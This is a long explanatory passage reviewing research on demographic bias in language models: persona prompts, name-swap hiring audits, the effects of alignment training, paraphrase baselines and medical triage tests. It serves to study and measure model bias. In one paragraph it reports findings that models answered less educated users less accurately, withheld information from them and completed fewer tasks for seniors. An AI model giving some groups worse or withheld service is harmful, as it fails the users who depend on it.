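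Perhaps any assigned role disrupts the game. Cao and colleagues cannot rule this out because they compared each identity with a prompt that assigned no role. A neutral role, such as Gupta and colleagues' "human", would have helped. Some of the other differences are small. The housework scores in Cao and colleagues' table all differ by multiples of two points, which suggests 50 tasks, so GPT-4o mini's fall from 52 to about 46 when assigned the role of a man would amount to three tasks. Scores on computer commands and database queries mostly changed by 5 points or less.

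Newer models' answers to exam questions seem to vary less across personas than ChatGPT-3.5's did. In *From Single to Societal* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on a set of hard science questions varied by only 2.2 points between genders. The gap rose to 10.8 points on a measure of trustworthiness when models with different identities interacted. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) also reports that models are highly resistant to changing their style of reasoning to suit an assigned identity.

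### Imitation or treatment?

A persona prompt tests how a model imitates members of a group, which is different from how it treats them. One of Gupta and colleagues' three instructions told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". A low score is not in itself a failure to follow that instruction, since most people cannot answer college chemistry questions and a faithful imitation of an average person would get many of them wrong. The problem is that scores differed between identities, because a physical disability gives nobody a reason to know less history. The experiment therefore shows that ChatGPT-3.5 reproduced a false stereotype when it played a disabled person, but not that it would have given a disabled user a worse answer to the same question.

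*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) provides evidence about where such imitations come from. Models learn from text that rarely states who wrote it. When a text does mention "a blind person", the author may well be an outsider writing about blind people. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that when a model is prompted to answer as a member of a group, its answers would resemble an outsider's impression of that group.

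Researchers recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models answered in the same roles, 100 times per question. For a question about what life is like with a given identity, the researchers compared the answers on six measures of similarity for each model, giving 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' impressions than to group members' own answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

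The models' answers were also more uniform than those of real group members on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, GPT-4's 100 answers to a question tended to fall into only three. More randomness did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. For some groups, names worked better than labels. For instance, answers given as "Darnell Pierre" were often closer to what Black men had written than answers given as "a Black man", probably because authors' names often accompany their texts.

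This supports the objection most strongly for questions about opinion and experience. Wang and colleagues found little sign that the models imitated outsiders in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic, and exam questions are narrower still. But the reasons ChatGPT-3.5 gave for declining to answer them leave little doubt that stereotypes influenced its responses too.

Adopted identities can still be useful to an auditor, because they exposed an association that contradicted ChatGPT-3.5's answers to direct questions. The same association might affect its answers to users. To find out, the auditor would have to ask the same questions with "I am physically disabled" instead of "You are physically disabled". A tutoring product with a disabled character is also faulty if the character refuses to do mathematics, even if the model treats disabled users well.

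### When a different answer is a better one

Even a well-designed test of user identity cannot show whether the answers should be the same. Weeber and colleagues give an example in which they should differ. Extreme tiredness and nausea may not be an emergency for most men, but for many women they are symptoms of a heart attack. A chatbot is right to urge a woman with these symptoms to seek help sooner, but a test that required identical answers would penalise it. Kearney and colleagues had a doctor check their medical questions to exclude cases like this.

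By contrast, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models answered less accurately when the user had less education or weaker English, and that Claude withheld information from less educated users more often. Lower accuracy is worse service for any user, whereas simpler wording might have suited these users. When a task has a checkable result, an auditor can therefore identify worse service without deciding how much adaptation is appropriate. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested nine models that operate a computer on the user's behalf. The models completed fewer tasks for simulated users than when they received the original requests, and the drop was largest for seniors and smallest for experts.

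Advice and recommendations rarely have one correct answer, so the auditor needs another standard. *ConMem* (2026) compares a chatbot's answers with and without a stored memory about the user. It counts changes as useful if they are relevant, supported by what the user has said and suitably limited in scope, and as risks if they are unsupported, over-generalised or invasive of privacy. The heart-attack warning meets this standard because the user's sex is directly relevant to what her symptoms may mean.

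Recommendations based on a guess about the user's race are much harder to defend. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots made racially stereotyped recommendations whether users revealed their race deliberately or only through indirect hints, and that the answers obscured the influence of race. Users who mention their background to get tailored suggestions may welcome them. But when the model infers a user's background, the user has not asked for tailored suggestions and may never learn why they received them.

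## What name swaps have found in language models' decisions

Since late 2023, researchers have run swap tests on dozens of language models. Most recent models either show no preference between White and Black names or slightly favour Black names, whereas human employers favoured White names. Most of the models also slightly favour women. How robust these findings are, and what we can infer from them about the models, depends on what each experiment kept constant.

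### The first audits

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions about decisions such as whether to approve a loan, a visa or parole, and kept 70 of them. Each question described a person, and the researchers filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races to produce 9,450 versions. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) later excluded five of the 70 questions as flawed.

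The researchers recorded the probability Claude 2.0 assigned to "yes", which can reveal a shift too small to change the answer. With a 60-year-old white man as the baseline, the model was more likely to approve women, non-binary people and people of the other races, and less likely to approve people over 60. Rewriting the questions as bulleted lists or emotional pleas changed the size of these effects but not their direction.

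Gaebler and colleagues used real résumés and interview transcripts from 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and titles. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated the versions from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. The differences were at most about 0.2 standard deviations, or less than a fifth of a point. One applicant's rating could vary by more than that between runs, so the effect is visible only in averages over many applications.

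The models may have favoured minority teachers because the district has a racially diverse student body. To check, Gaebler and colleagues replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia. GPT-3.5, the only model they retested, showed much the same preferences.

### Fourteen models, one set of applications

Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models the same task, so the models' results can be compared directly. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and made four pairs of profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively White in one and distinctively Black in the other. They gave the models one profile at a time and instructed them to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

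GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. In 953 pairs only the White name got a "yes", and in 443 only the Black name did. Chance, including random variation between runs, would almost never split these 1,396 pairs so unevenly. The names therefore affected the model's decisions on these applications, and on balance they helped the White-named applicants. The result could differ with other jobs, other instructions or more information about the employer.

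None of the thirteen later models favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 3.01 points (Llama 3.1 8B), and the other four showed no significant gap. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are no longer significant after a correction for testing fourteen models.

For thirteen of the models, Gao and colleagues also compared men's and women's names, using 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap.

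The change is clearest in OpenAI's models. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured White or male names, and the flip rates are calculated from the published counts of discordant pairs.

| Model | Release | Race gap (points) | Race flip rate | Sex gap (points) | Sex flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 | 4.3% |
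| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | 11.7% | −0.68 | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | 7.4% | +0.11 | 7.1% |

The net gaps shrank almost to nothing, but the flip rates did not. GPT-5.4 mini changed its answer with the name more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, though the changes favored each race nearly equally often. The model may react to particular names regardless of race, or its answers on borderline profiles may be unstable. Gao and colleagues did not swap one White name for another, so their data cannot distinguish these explanations. The data for GPT-5.4 mini rule out a net preference of more than about half a point for either race on these applications, but they cannot show that the name makes no difference.

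### Did the direction reverse?

Gao and colleagues attribute the differences between model generations to alignment training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and conform to human preferences. In their interpretation, early models reproduced the pro-White pattern in their training text, the next generation overcorrected, and the newest are approaching neutrality. Because every model judged the same profiles, the differences in their judgments must come from the models. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini differ in much more than alignment training, and the comparison cannot show which difference caused the change. The later move towards neutrality is clear for sex but less certain for race, where the confidence intervals of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini overlap.

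The apparent reversal over time also depends on a single model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude 2.0, released the same year, already favoured women and non-white people in Tamkin and colleagues' questions. Even GPT-3.5 did so in Gaebler and colleagues' teaching applications. They used a version from January 2024, whereas Gao and colleagues give May 2023 as the release date of theirs, so the model may have changed. The two experiments also differed in the jobs, the materials, the cues and the form of the answer, any of which could have reversed the result. The evidence therefore supports a reversal between GPT-3.5 Turbo and its successors on one set of applications, but not a general difference between models from 2023 and later ones.

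As a further argument for a common cause in alignment training, Gao and colleagues say that models that favour Black names also tend to favour women's names. The correlation between the two preferences, calculated from their published gaps, is about 0.3 across the thirteen models and about zero without GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, had by far the largest preference for women and no significant preference by race.

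A newer audit, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), found no clear preference. It tested five models from 2026 on hiring, lending and emergency triage, using 40 names and 12 basic profiles in each field. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, Black names succeeded 0.2 points less often than White ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. One of the five models, Qwen3.5-397B, had favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' audit. The newer estimate is an average over five models, so it does not directly contradict that result, but it makes it seem less likely that current models generally favour Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran also point out that earlier audits differed in their models, materials, cues and measures all at once, so a disagreement between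 two of them cannot be traced to any one of these.

### The size of a gap

The models that Gao and colleagues tested approved between 13% and 91% of the profiles, and the same gap in percentage points means different things at different approval rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 2.12 points is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among large US companies, but the model approved about nine in ten profiles, while the companies contacted about a quarter of applicants. White names therefore got 9% more contacts than Black names from the companies but only about 2% more approvals from the model. The model rejected roughly 10% of the Black names and 8% of the White ones, so a Black name was about a quarter more likely to be rejected, whereas it was only 3% more likely to get no contact from the companies.

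Researchers often avoid this problem by using log odds. If a group succeeds with probability $p$, its log odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the difference between two groups is

$$\ln\frac{p_W}{1-p_W} - \ln\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}.$$

This measure has the same magnitude whether one counts successes or failures. It is about 0.12 for the companies and 0.26 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so by this measure the model's preference was more than twice as strong as the companies'.

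Some gaps are large. Among profiles that were identical except for the name, Claude 3 Haiku approved only a quarter overall and favoured women by 5.80 percentage points, approving about 28% of the women and 22% of the men. The men's rate is 79% of the women's, and US regulators treat a ratio of 80% or lower between two groups' selection rates as a warning sign.

### Before and after alignment training

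Researchers can find out what alignment training does by comparing versions of a model from before and after the training. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) did this in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, as part of a study of 29 models. Nine were base models, trained only to continue text, and twenty had also undergone alignment training.

The researchers invented applicants for 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. Each résumé contained a block of text stating the applicant's sex, race and whether they reported a disability. Every model made 70,800 choices between two applicants for the same job. The two always had different qualifications as well, so this was not an attribute swap, and it yields no flip rate. Instead, the researchers estimated how much each characteristic contributed to the choice:

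$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose } i)}{P(\text{choose } j)} = \sum_d \beta_d\,(d_i - d_j) + \text{qualifications} + \text{order}.$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if applicant $i$ has a given trait and 0 if not, and $\beta_d$ is the effect of that trait on the log odds of being chosen. As in the experiments on employers, the estimate of the average effect is sound because the researchers varied the traits independently of the qualifications.

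Across the aligned models, the effect was +0.119 for women, +0.079 for Black applicants and −0.066 for disabled applicants. Between two equally qualified applicants who differ in one trait, the woman would win about 53% of the time, the Black applicant 52% and the disabled applicant 48%. Every aligned model favoured women and all but two favoured Black applicants, but the disability effect varied between models. Human employers treated Black and disabled applicants much worse in the experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, where Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than white ones, and disabled applicants 41% fewer than others.

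The advantage for women in Wang and colleagues' models was worth less than three months of work experience. They describe it as worth about a year of education, which sounds larger because the models gave a year of education less than a quarter of the weight of a year of experience.

For the ten aligned models that had a matching base model, Wang and colleagues report that alignment training increased the advantage of women by 396% and that of Black applicants by 413%, and worsened the penalty for disability by 152%. These percentages are large because the base models' preferences were very small. In a contest that would otherwise be even, a woman's chance of winning rose from 50.6% to 53.2%, a Black applicant's from 50.5% to 52.4%, and a disabled applicant's fell from 49.1% to 47.8%.

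A base model and its further-trained version share the same architecture and initial training, so the difference in their choices must come from the later training. A comparison between different models cannot support this causal claim. The comparison does not show which part of the later training was responsible. The base models had chosen almost at random, and the later training also increased the weight they gave to every qualification, by 235% to 352%.

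The effects of the traits look different when measured against those of the qualifications. Being a woman had the same effect as 1.2 years of education in the base models and 1.3 years in the aligned models. The figure for Black applicants rose from 0.9 to 1.0. The disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9, and also shrank relative to each of the other four qualifications. Applicants have reason to care about the absolute effects, since employers would use the aligned models. But the growth of the absolute disability penalty does not show that alignment training taught the models to penalise disability, because teaching a model to choose by what is in the résumé could amplify any leaning it already had.

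Wang and colleagues suggest that disabled applicants gained least because alignment data cover disability less. In the safety-related part of the training data for Olmo 3, a model with fully public data, 4.6% of samples mention disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap is wider among samples that argue for a group's equality. This fits their explanation, but they did not test it by training a model on more balanced data.

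A similar experiment with names gave weaker results. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also compared ten base models with their later versions, having them choose between two applicants. On average, the later training shifted choices towards Black and female names by 1.1 to 1.5 points. The shift for race came almost entirely from Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Their base versions penalised Black names by 7.1 and 6.5 points, and their later versions were close to neutral, so training removed a penalty rather than amplifying an advantage. The shift towards female names fell to 0.5 points when one outlier was excluded, but remained significant.

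The most consistent change Bone and colleagues found concerned age, which they signalled by year of graduation. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to applicants over 45 relative to those under 35, and the average shift was 3.6 points. Together, the two studies give reasonable support to the claim that alignment training increases the preference for women. The claim about race depends much more on which models the auditor tests and how.

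### Names and explicit statements

The choice of cue may explain some of this disagreement, because models tend to react more strongly to a stated attribute than to a name, as Weeber and colleagues found when they varied the user's identity. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced stated race and gender with names, Claude 2.0's preferences became much smaller, and its preference for Black people was no longer significant. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues found a similar difference in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), which tested three models on users' requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They measured how each cue shifted the answers to thousands of questions, then compared the shifts for Black and white users. The two sets of shifts were almost identical when the cue was a name, with a correlation of about 0.99, but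 the correlation was about 0.89 with explicit statements, so the models distinguished more between the groups.

A name is a weaker signal than an explicit statement, and a model that misses it will treat both versions alike. But weak signals cannot explain every difference between cues. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave models moral dilemmas and either stated a person's race and gender or hid them in a logic puzzle. With the puzzle, the models decided against that person's interests more often, by 4.4 points on average. The difference remained when the researchers counted only cases where the model had worked out the identity correctly. An explicit statement may therefore prompt a model to treat the person more favourably, as well as telling it who they are. However, solving a puzzle is an unusual way to learn someone's race, so the same may not hold for names.

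Gao and colleagues found small gaps using names, while Wang and colleagues found larger-sounding effects using explicit statements. Comparing these results doesn't isolate the influence of the cue, even though four models appear in both studies, because the models made different kinds of decisions. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the models judged each applicant against a standard, so a slight preference mattered only for applicants close to it, and a model that approved nearly everyone had few of those. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the models had to choose one of two applicants, so a slight preference could decide any close contest. Requiring a choice can itself create large differences. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports a selection ratio of 0.39 in one comparison of résumés, but the disparity disappeared when the models could declare a tie.

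Converting both results to log odds would give them the same unit, but one would still measure the chance of meeting a standard and the other the chance of being chosen over a competitor. To isolate the effect of the type of cue, an auditor has to ask the same model the same question about the same people, once using names and once stating demographics explicitly, as Tamkin and colleagues did with Claude 2.0.

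## Whether the attribute caused the change

A model that changes its decision when an applicant's name changes may be reacting to the race or sex that the name signals. It may also be reacting to the new wording, or its answer may have changed at random. To distinguish these explanations, an auditor needs to know how often the decision changes when the attribute stays the same.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that audits of language models have usually left out this comparison. When they added it to several published audits, most of the apparent bias looked no different from a general sensitivity to wording.

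### The argument from wording

A language model reads only text, so an auditor who wants to change a patient's sex has to change words. The auditor might replace "male" with "female", change the pronouns or choose a new name, but any such edit changes the wording along with the sex. Yang and colleagues add a second premise, supported by earlier research, that language models react to wording even when the meaning stays the same. If both premises are true, a changed answer could come from the sex, the wording or both, so a flip rate above zero does not by itself show that the model responds to sex.

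The same problem arises in medicine, where losing ten kilograms has no single effect because the effect depends on whether someone lost them through exercise, surgery or illness. An auditor could restrict the claim to one exact edit or repeat the test with many different edits. Yang and colleagues instead measure how much a harmless edit changes the answers, and conclude that the attribute had an effect only if swapping it changes them more.

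Such a harmless edit is a baseline perturbation. Their main one is a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens (words or pieces of words) as the swap, to within half a percentage point. They have GPT-5.2 reword the original until the shares match. In a 58-token question about arm pain, for example, swapping the patient's sex changes one token. The matching paraphrase also changes one, turning a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one.

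The paraphrase used for comparison should change about as much text as the attribute swap, because longer paraphrases cause more flips. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. Almost any swap would look harmless if it were compared with a heavy paraphrase.

### Flip rate, divergence and direction

The result also depends on how the auditor measures change. The invented figures below give the probability that a model recommends treatment for four male patients, before and after each of two edits.

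| Patient | Original | Sex changed to female | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 82% | 92% |
| 2 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 55% | 43% | 43% |
| 4 | 27% | 18% | 38% |

If the model recommends treatment whenever the probability is above 50%, each edit flips only patient 3's recommendation, so the flip rate is 25% for both. The flip rate does not count patient 2, whose probability fell by almost as much.

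Jensen-Shannon divergence counts such changes too. It compares the two sets of answer probabilities, $P$ before the edit and $Q$ after it, with their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}.$$

The sums are over the possible answers, here "yes" and "no". The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no answer has a nonzero probability in both. For patient 3 it is about 0.01, and the average over the four patients is about 0.009 for both edits.

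By both measures the two edits are equally disruptive, yet their effects are quite different. The swap lowers the log odds of treatment by 0.5 for every patient. The paraphrase lowers them by 0.5 for patients 2 and 3 and raises them by 0.5 for patients 1 and 4. Detecting this requires a signed measure. Let $y'_i$ be the log odds for patient $i$ after the swap and $y''_i$ the log odds after the paraphrase, and let $d_i$ be 1 if the swap made the patient female and −1 if it made the patient male. Yang and colleagues fit the regression

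$$y'_i - y''_i = \beta\, d_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the swap's direction does not explain. Because $d_i$ is always 1 or −1, the estimate of $\beta$ is just the average of $d_i(y'_i - y''_i)$. In the example the four differences are −1, 0, 0 and −1, so $\beta$ is −0.5. If the sample contains as many women as men, any shift that a swap causes regardless of its direction cancels out.

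### What the paraphrases explained

Yang and colleagues first used 919 multiple-choice diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, leaving out those in which the patient's sex matters. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's sex and 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). A larger model from the same family changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, but the difference was clearer (p = 0.04).

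They then reanalysed MedPerturb, a study that had reported that a patient's gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. Two versions of Llama 3.1 judged from 100 patient descriptions whether each patient could manage at home, whether they should see a doctor, and whether they needed tests or a referral. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "maybe", or added colourful language such as exclamations. Four edits, three questions, two models and five measures made 120 tests. After correction for the number of tests, only five were significant. All five concerned colourful language in the smaller model, so none showed a significant effect of gender.

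*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a formal test of whether an edit to the input changed a model's behaviour. The auditor collects many answers to each version of the input and measures how similar in meaning the answers are, both within each version and between versions. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the two versions many times. If the shuffled sets rarely differ as much as the real ones, the auditor concludes that the edit changed the model's behaviour. This test rules out random variation, but the edit's wording, rather than the attribute, could still have caused the change, because a paraphrase can change a model's behaviour too.

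Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on MedPerturb. The edit's effect exceeded random variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, including two for the gender swap in the larger model. Only two of those 14 effects also exceeded the paraphrase's effect, and neither involved the gender swap. The two tests use different statistics, which may account for part of the drop from 14 to two.

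They also asked the two Llama models the decision questions from Tamkin and colleagues, on which Claude 2.0 had favoured women and non-white people. In the larger model, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. But none of the 14 changes of race, gender or age altered the answers significantly more than a paraphrase of the same length did.

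The test might have found so little because it can't detect effects. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's sex and asked "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 points more often than after a paraphrase, and the larger one in 96%. As a negative control, they kept the question and made the patient one year older. In the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046). The test therefore detects very large effects and rarely produces false positives, but the controls don't show whether it would detect an effect of two or three points.

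A final experiment shows that counterfactual perturbation can detect a subtle effect if the auditor measures the direction of the change in the model's output. Two Qwen3 models classified the people in 4,472 short biographies as professors or nurses. Changing a man into a woman lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, far more than chance could explain. The swap flipped only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase, because the models usually favoured one answer strongly, and their log odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20. If those log odds followed a bell curve centred on zero, a shift of 0.5 would flip only about 1% of answers. The same shift would matter much more in a close decision, where it would lower a 50% chance of "professor" to 38%.

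### Flips that cancel and shifts that do not

The argument from wording is a convincing criticism of flip rates. If a model reacts erratically to any edit, a swap will flip some decisions even if the model does not treat the groups differently. A baseline is indispensable for questions such as "which of these four diagnoses is right?", because no answer is more favourable than another and so the flips have no direction to measure.

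The argument is much weaker against the net gap, because erratic flips in opposite directions roughly cancel over many pairs. Erratic responses to new names therefore poorly explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo favored White names in Gao and colleagues' audit.

The reanalysis of Tamkin and colleagues' questions is weaker because all five of its measures ignore the direction of a shift. In the larger Llama model, each of the four non-white descriptions raised the log odds of a "yes" by between 0.69 and 1.00. Yang and colleagues do not report the average signed shift for the paraphrases. If it was close to zero, the model may well favour non-white people on these questions, even though paraphrases moved individual answers just as far. Yang and colleagues left out the signed regression because it suits an attribute with two opposite values better than 14 comparisons with a single reference person, but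 they could have made a simpler comparison of average shifts.

Wording can also push answers consistently in one direction, so that its effects don't cancel out in an average. Yang and colleagues found this when they repeated Q-Pain, a study of whether models recommend pain relief equally to different groups. GPT-2 Large, the old, small model used in the original study, treated groups significantly differently in 5 of 28 comparisons, mostly to the disadvantage of Asian men. But paraphrasing the descriptions also shifted its average probability of refusing treatment significantly in 18 of the 28. That shift does not explain the differences between groups, because the descriptions of an Asian man and a Hispanic man came from the same template, whereas the paraphrases replaced some of the original wording with another model's prose.

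A name audit is more likely to go wrong because of a quirk in how the model reacts to an individual name. Suppose that each name raises or lowers an applicant's success rate by an amount of its own, unrelated to race, with a standard deviation of $s$. If the auditor uses $k$ names per group, these quirks alone produce a gap between the groups with a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}.$$

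If $s$ is 2 points and each group has one name, that is 2.8 points, larger than almost every race gap in Gao and colleagues' audit. More applications would not reduce it, because the same two names would appear on all of them. With 18 names per group, it falls to 0.7 points. The auditor therefore needs many names and a significance test that treats the names as a sample.

### Is a paraphrase too high a bar?

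Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, especially in medicine. A doctor might well read "fairly intense" pain differently from "somewhat intense" pain. If some paraphrases give the model a legitimate reason to change its answer, a swap needs a larger effect to count as significant than it would if all the paraphrases were harmless.

Comparing a swap with paraphrases can hide an effect even when the paraphrases are perfect. Replacing "he" with "she" might disturb a model less than an unusual synonym of the same length does. Suppose the new pronouns flip 5% of answers through wording alone and the patient's sex flips another 9%, for a total of 14%. If a paraphrase also flips 14%, the test would find nothing, even though sex decided the answer in 9% of cases. Those changes matter to patients even if a synonym could have caused them too. The test shows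 whether a swap disturbs the model more than other edits do, which is a stricter standard than whether the attribute has any influence.

A null result from a small sample also doesn't rule out a real effect. On MedQA, the p-value of 0.27 implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the true excess, estimated at 0.8 points, could plausibly be as high as about 3. MedPerturb has only 100 patients, and on one of its three questions the smaller model answered "yes" for 99 of them, so the flip rate was very unlikely to reveal an effect. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, Jensen-Shannon divergence reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. But computing it requires the model's answer probabilities, which some companies do not disclose.

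### What else a name signals

Using many names averages out the quirks of individual names, but not the associations that a group's names share. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name can signal a mixture of ancestry, class and culture. A model that favours "Emily" over "Lakisha" may be reacting to the social class it associates with each name.

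Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign that class explained employers' choices, but the names they used do differ by class. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an audit of housing recommendations, sorted names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's list by how educated the mothers of children with each name were, compared with other mothers of the same race. In one of the two pools, 11 of 18 names fell in the highest quarter and none in the lowest. In the other, none of the 14 names fell in the highest quarter and two fell in the lowest. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked how people perceived the names they used and found that apparent social status followed the intended race. They therefore describe any difference they find as a response to everything the name conveys, including how familiar it is.

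Names can also suggest an age or a foreign background. Someone named Gary is probably older than someone named Jayden. One of the published lists that Tonneau and colleagues used for Black men includes Mamadou and Ibrahima, which are common in West Africa, alongside Tyquan and Jamarcus. A model might treat the first two differently because it associates them with immigrants. The choice of list could therefore affect an audit's result, and lists vary widely. Tonneau and colleagues drew on three, and no name appeared in all three for any group.

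An auditor can reduce these problems by choosing names that match on class and age, or by stating the applicant's age and background in both versions. Swapping names within a group, such as replacing one Black woman's name with another's, shows how much the model reacts to a change of name when race and sex stay the same. This is a closer comparison than a paraphrase because it edits the same part of the text. But it cannot reveal whether the model reacts to the race or the class that all the names in a group suggest.

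### Repeated runs and same-group names in emergency triage

*EQUITRIAGE* shows how much these checks can change the reading of an audit. The researchers built 9,346 pairs of emergency cases from real hospital records, changing the patient's sex and first name between versions. Five models assigned each case an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Besides the flip rate, the researchers calculated the ratio of flips that gave the woman the less urgent level to those that gave it to the man.

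A "blind" version of the test left out the patient's name, sex and age and changed the remaining pronouns to "they". This was intended as a remedy for bias, but it also measures random variation, because the two texts in each pair had differed only in name and sex and should be identical once those are removed.

| Model | Flip rate, sex and name swapped | Ratio | Flip rate, identity removed | Ratio |
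|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% | 0.93 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% | 0.99 |

*EQUITRIAGE* concludes that all five models are sensitive to gender because their flip rates exceed 5%, a threshold the researchers had set in advance to allow for random variation. The last two columns undermine that conclusion for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, which gave different answers about as often, or more often, when the two versions were apparently identical. The comparison isn't perfect, since a case without an age may be harder to triage, making the answers less stable. But only Gemini and GPT-4.1 Nano flipped clearly more often when the patient's identity changed.

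The ratios are more informative. With the identity removed, they were all close to 1, as expected from random variation. Gemini's 1.22 is based on only about 50 flips, so it is compatible with 1. With the swap, DeepSeek's ratio rose to 2.15, with roughly 770 flips against the woman and 360 against the man, a net gap of 4.4 points. For chest pain, 91 flips went against the woman and 10 against the man. Nemotron's flip rate was more than three times DeepSeek's, but its net gap was only about 1.8 points, against the man. Ranking the models by flip rate would have made Nemotron look the most biased, far ahead of DeepSeek.

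The researchers also changed one thing at a time. In the tests of DeepSeek, replacing patients' names with others from the same race and sex, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, changed 9.9% of the urgency levels, with a ratio of 1.02. Changing only the stated sex changed 11.0%, with a ratio of 1.57. The flip rates are almost the same, but only the change of sex consistently worked against women. This is good evidence that DeepSeek's decisions depend on the patient's sex, which the flip rate alone would not have shown.

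For Gemini, the same-group swap changed 18.5% of the levels, whereas running 499 unchanged cases twice changed 0.4%. However, the researchers sent the altered cases through a different online service from the originals, and apparently compared the new answers with the old ones. Changing the name, changing the sex and removing both all produced flip rates between 18.0% and 19.2%. Such similar rates from different edits suggest that the change of service caused many of the flips.

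*EQUITRIAGE* also attributes part of DeepSeek's bias to age. The ratio was 1.25 when the researchers removed name and sex but kept age, and 1.00 when they also removed age. But the 1.25 comes from comparing altered cases with the originals, while the 1.00 comes from comparing two apparently identical texts, which would give a ratio of about 1 in any model. The difference is therefore weak evidence about the effect of age.

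Repeated runs can also mislead when an auditor compares more than two versions. Suppose a model approves a doubtful case at random 10% of the time. Two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but six runs will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time. An auditor who tried six names and used two repeated runs as the baseline would find bias in a model that had none. Morla and colleagues proved the general result after making this mistake in an earlier draft. They had treated a spread of scores across six groups as substantial because it was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs, but random variation alone would give a factor of about 2.25.

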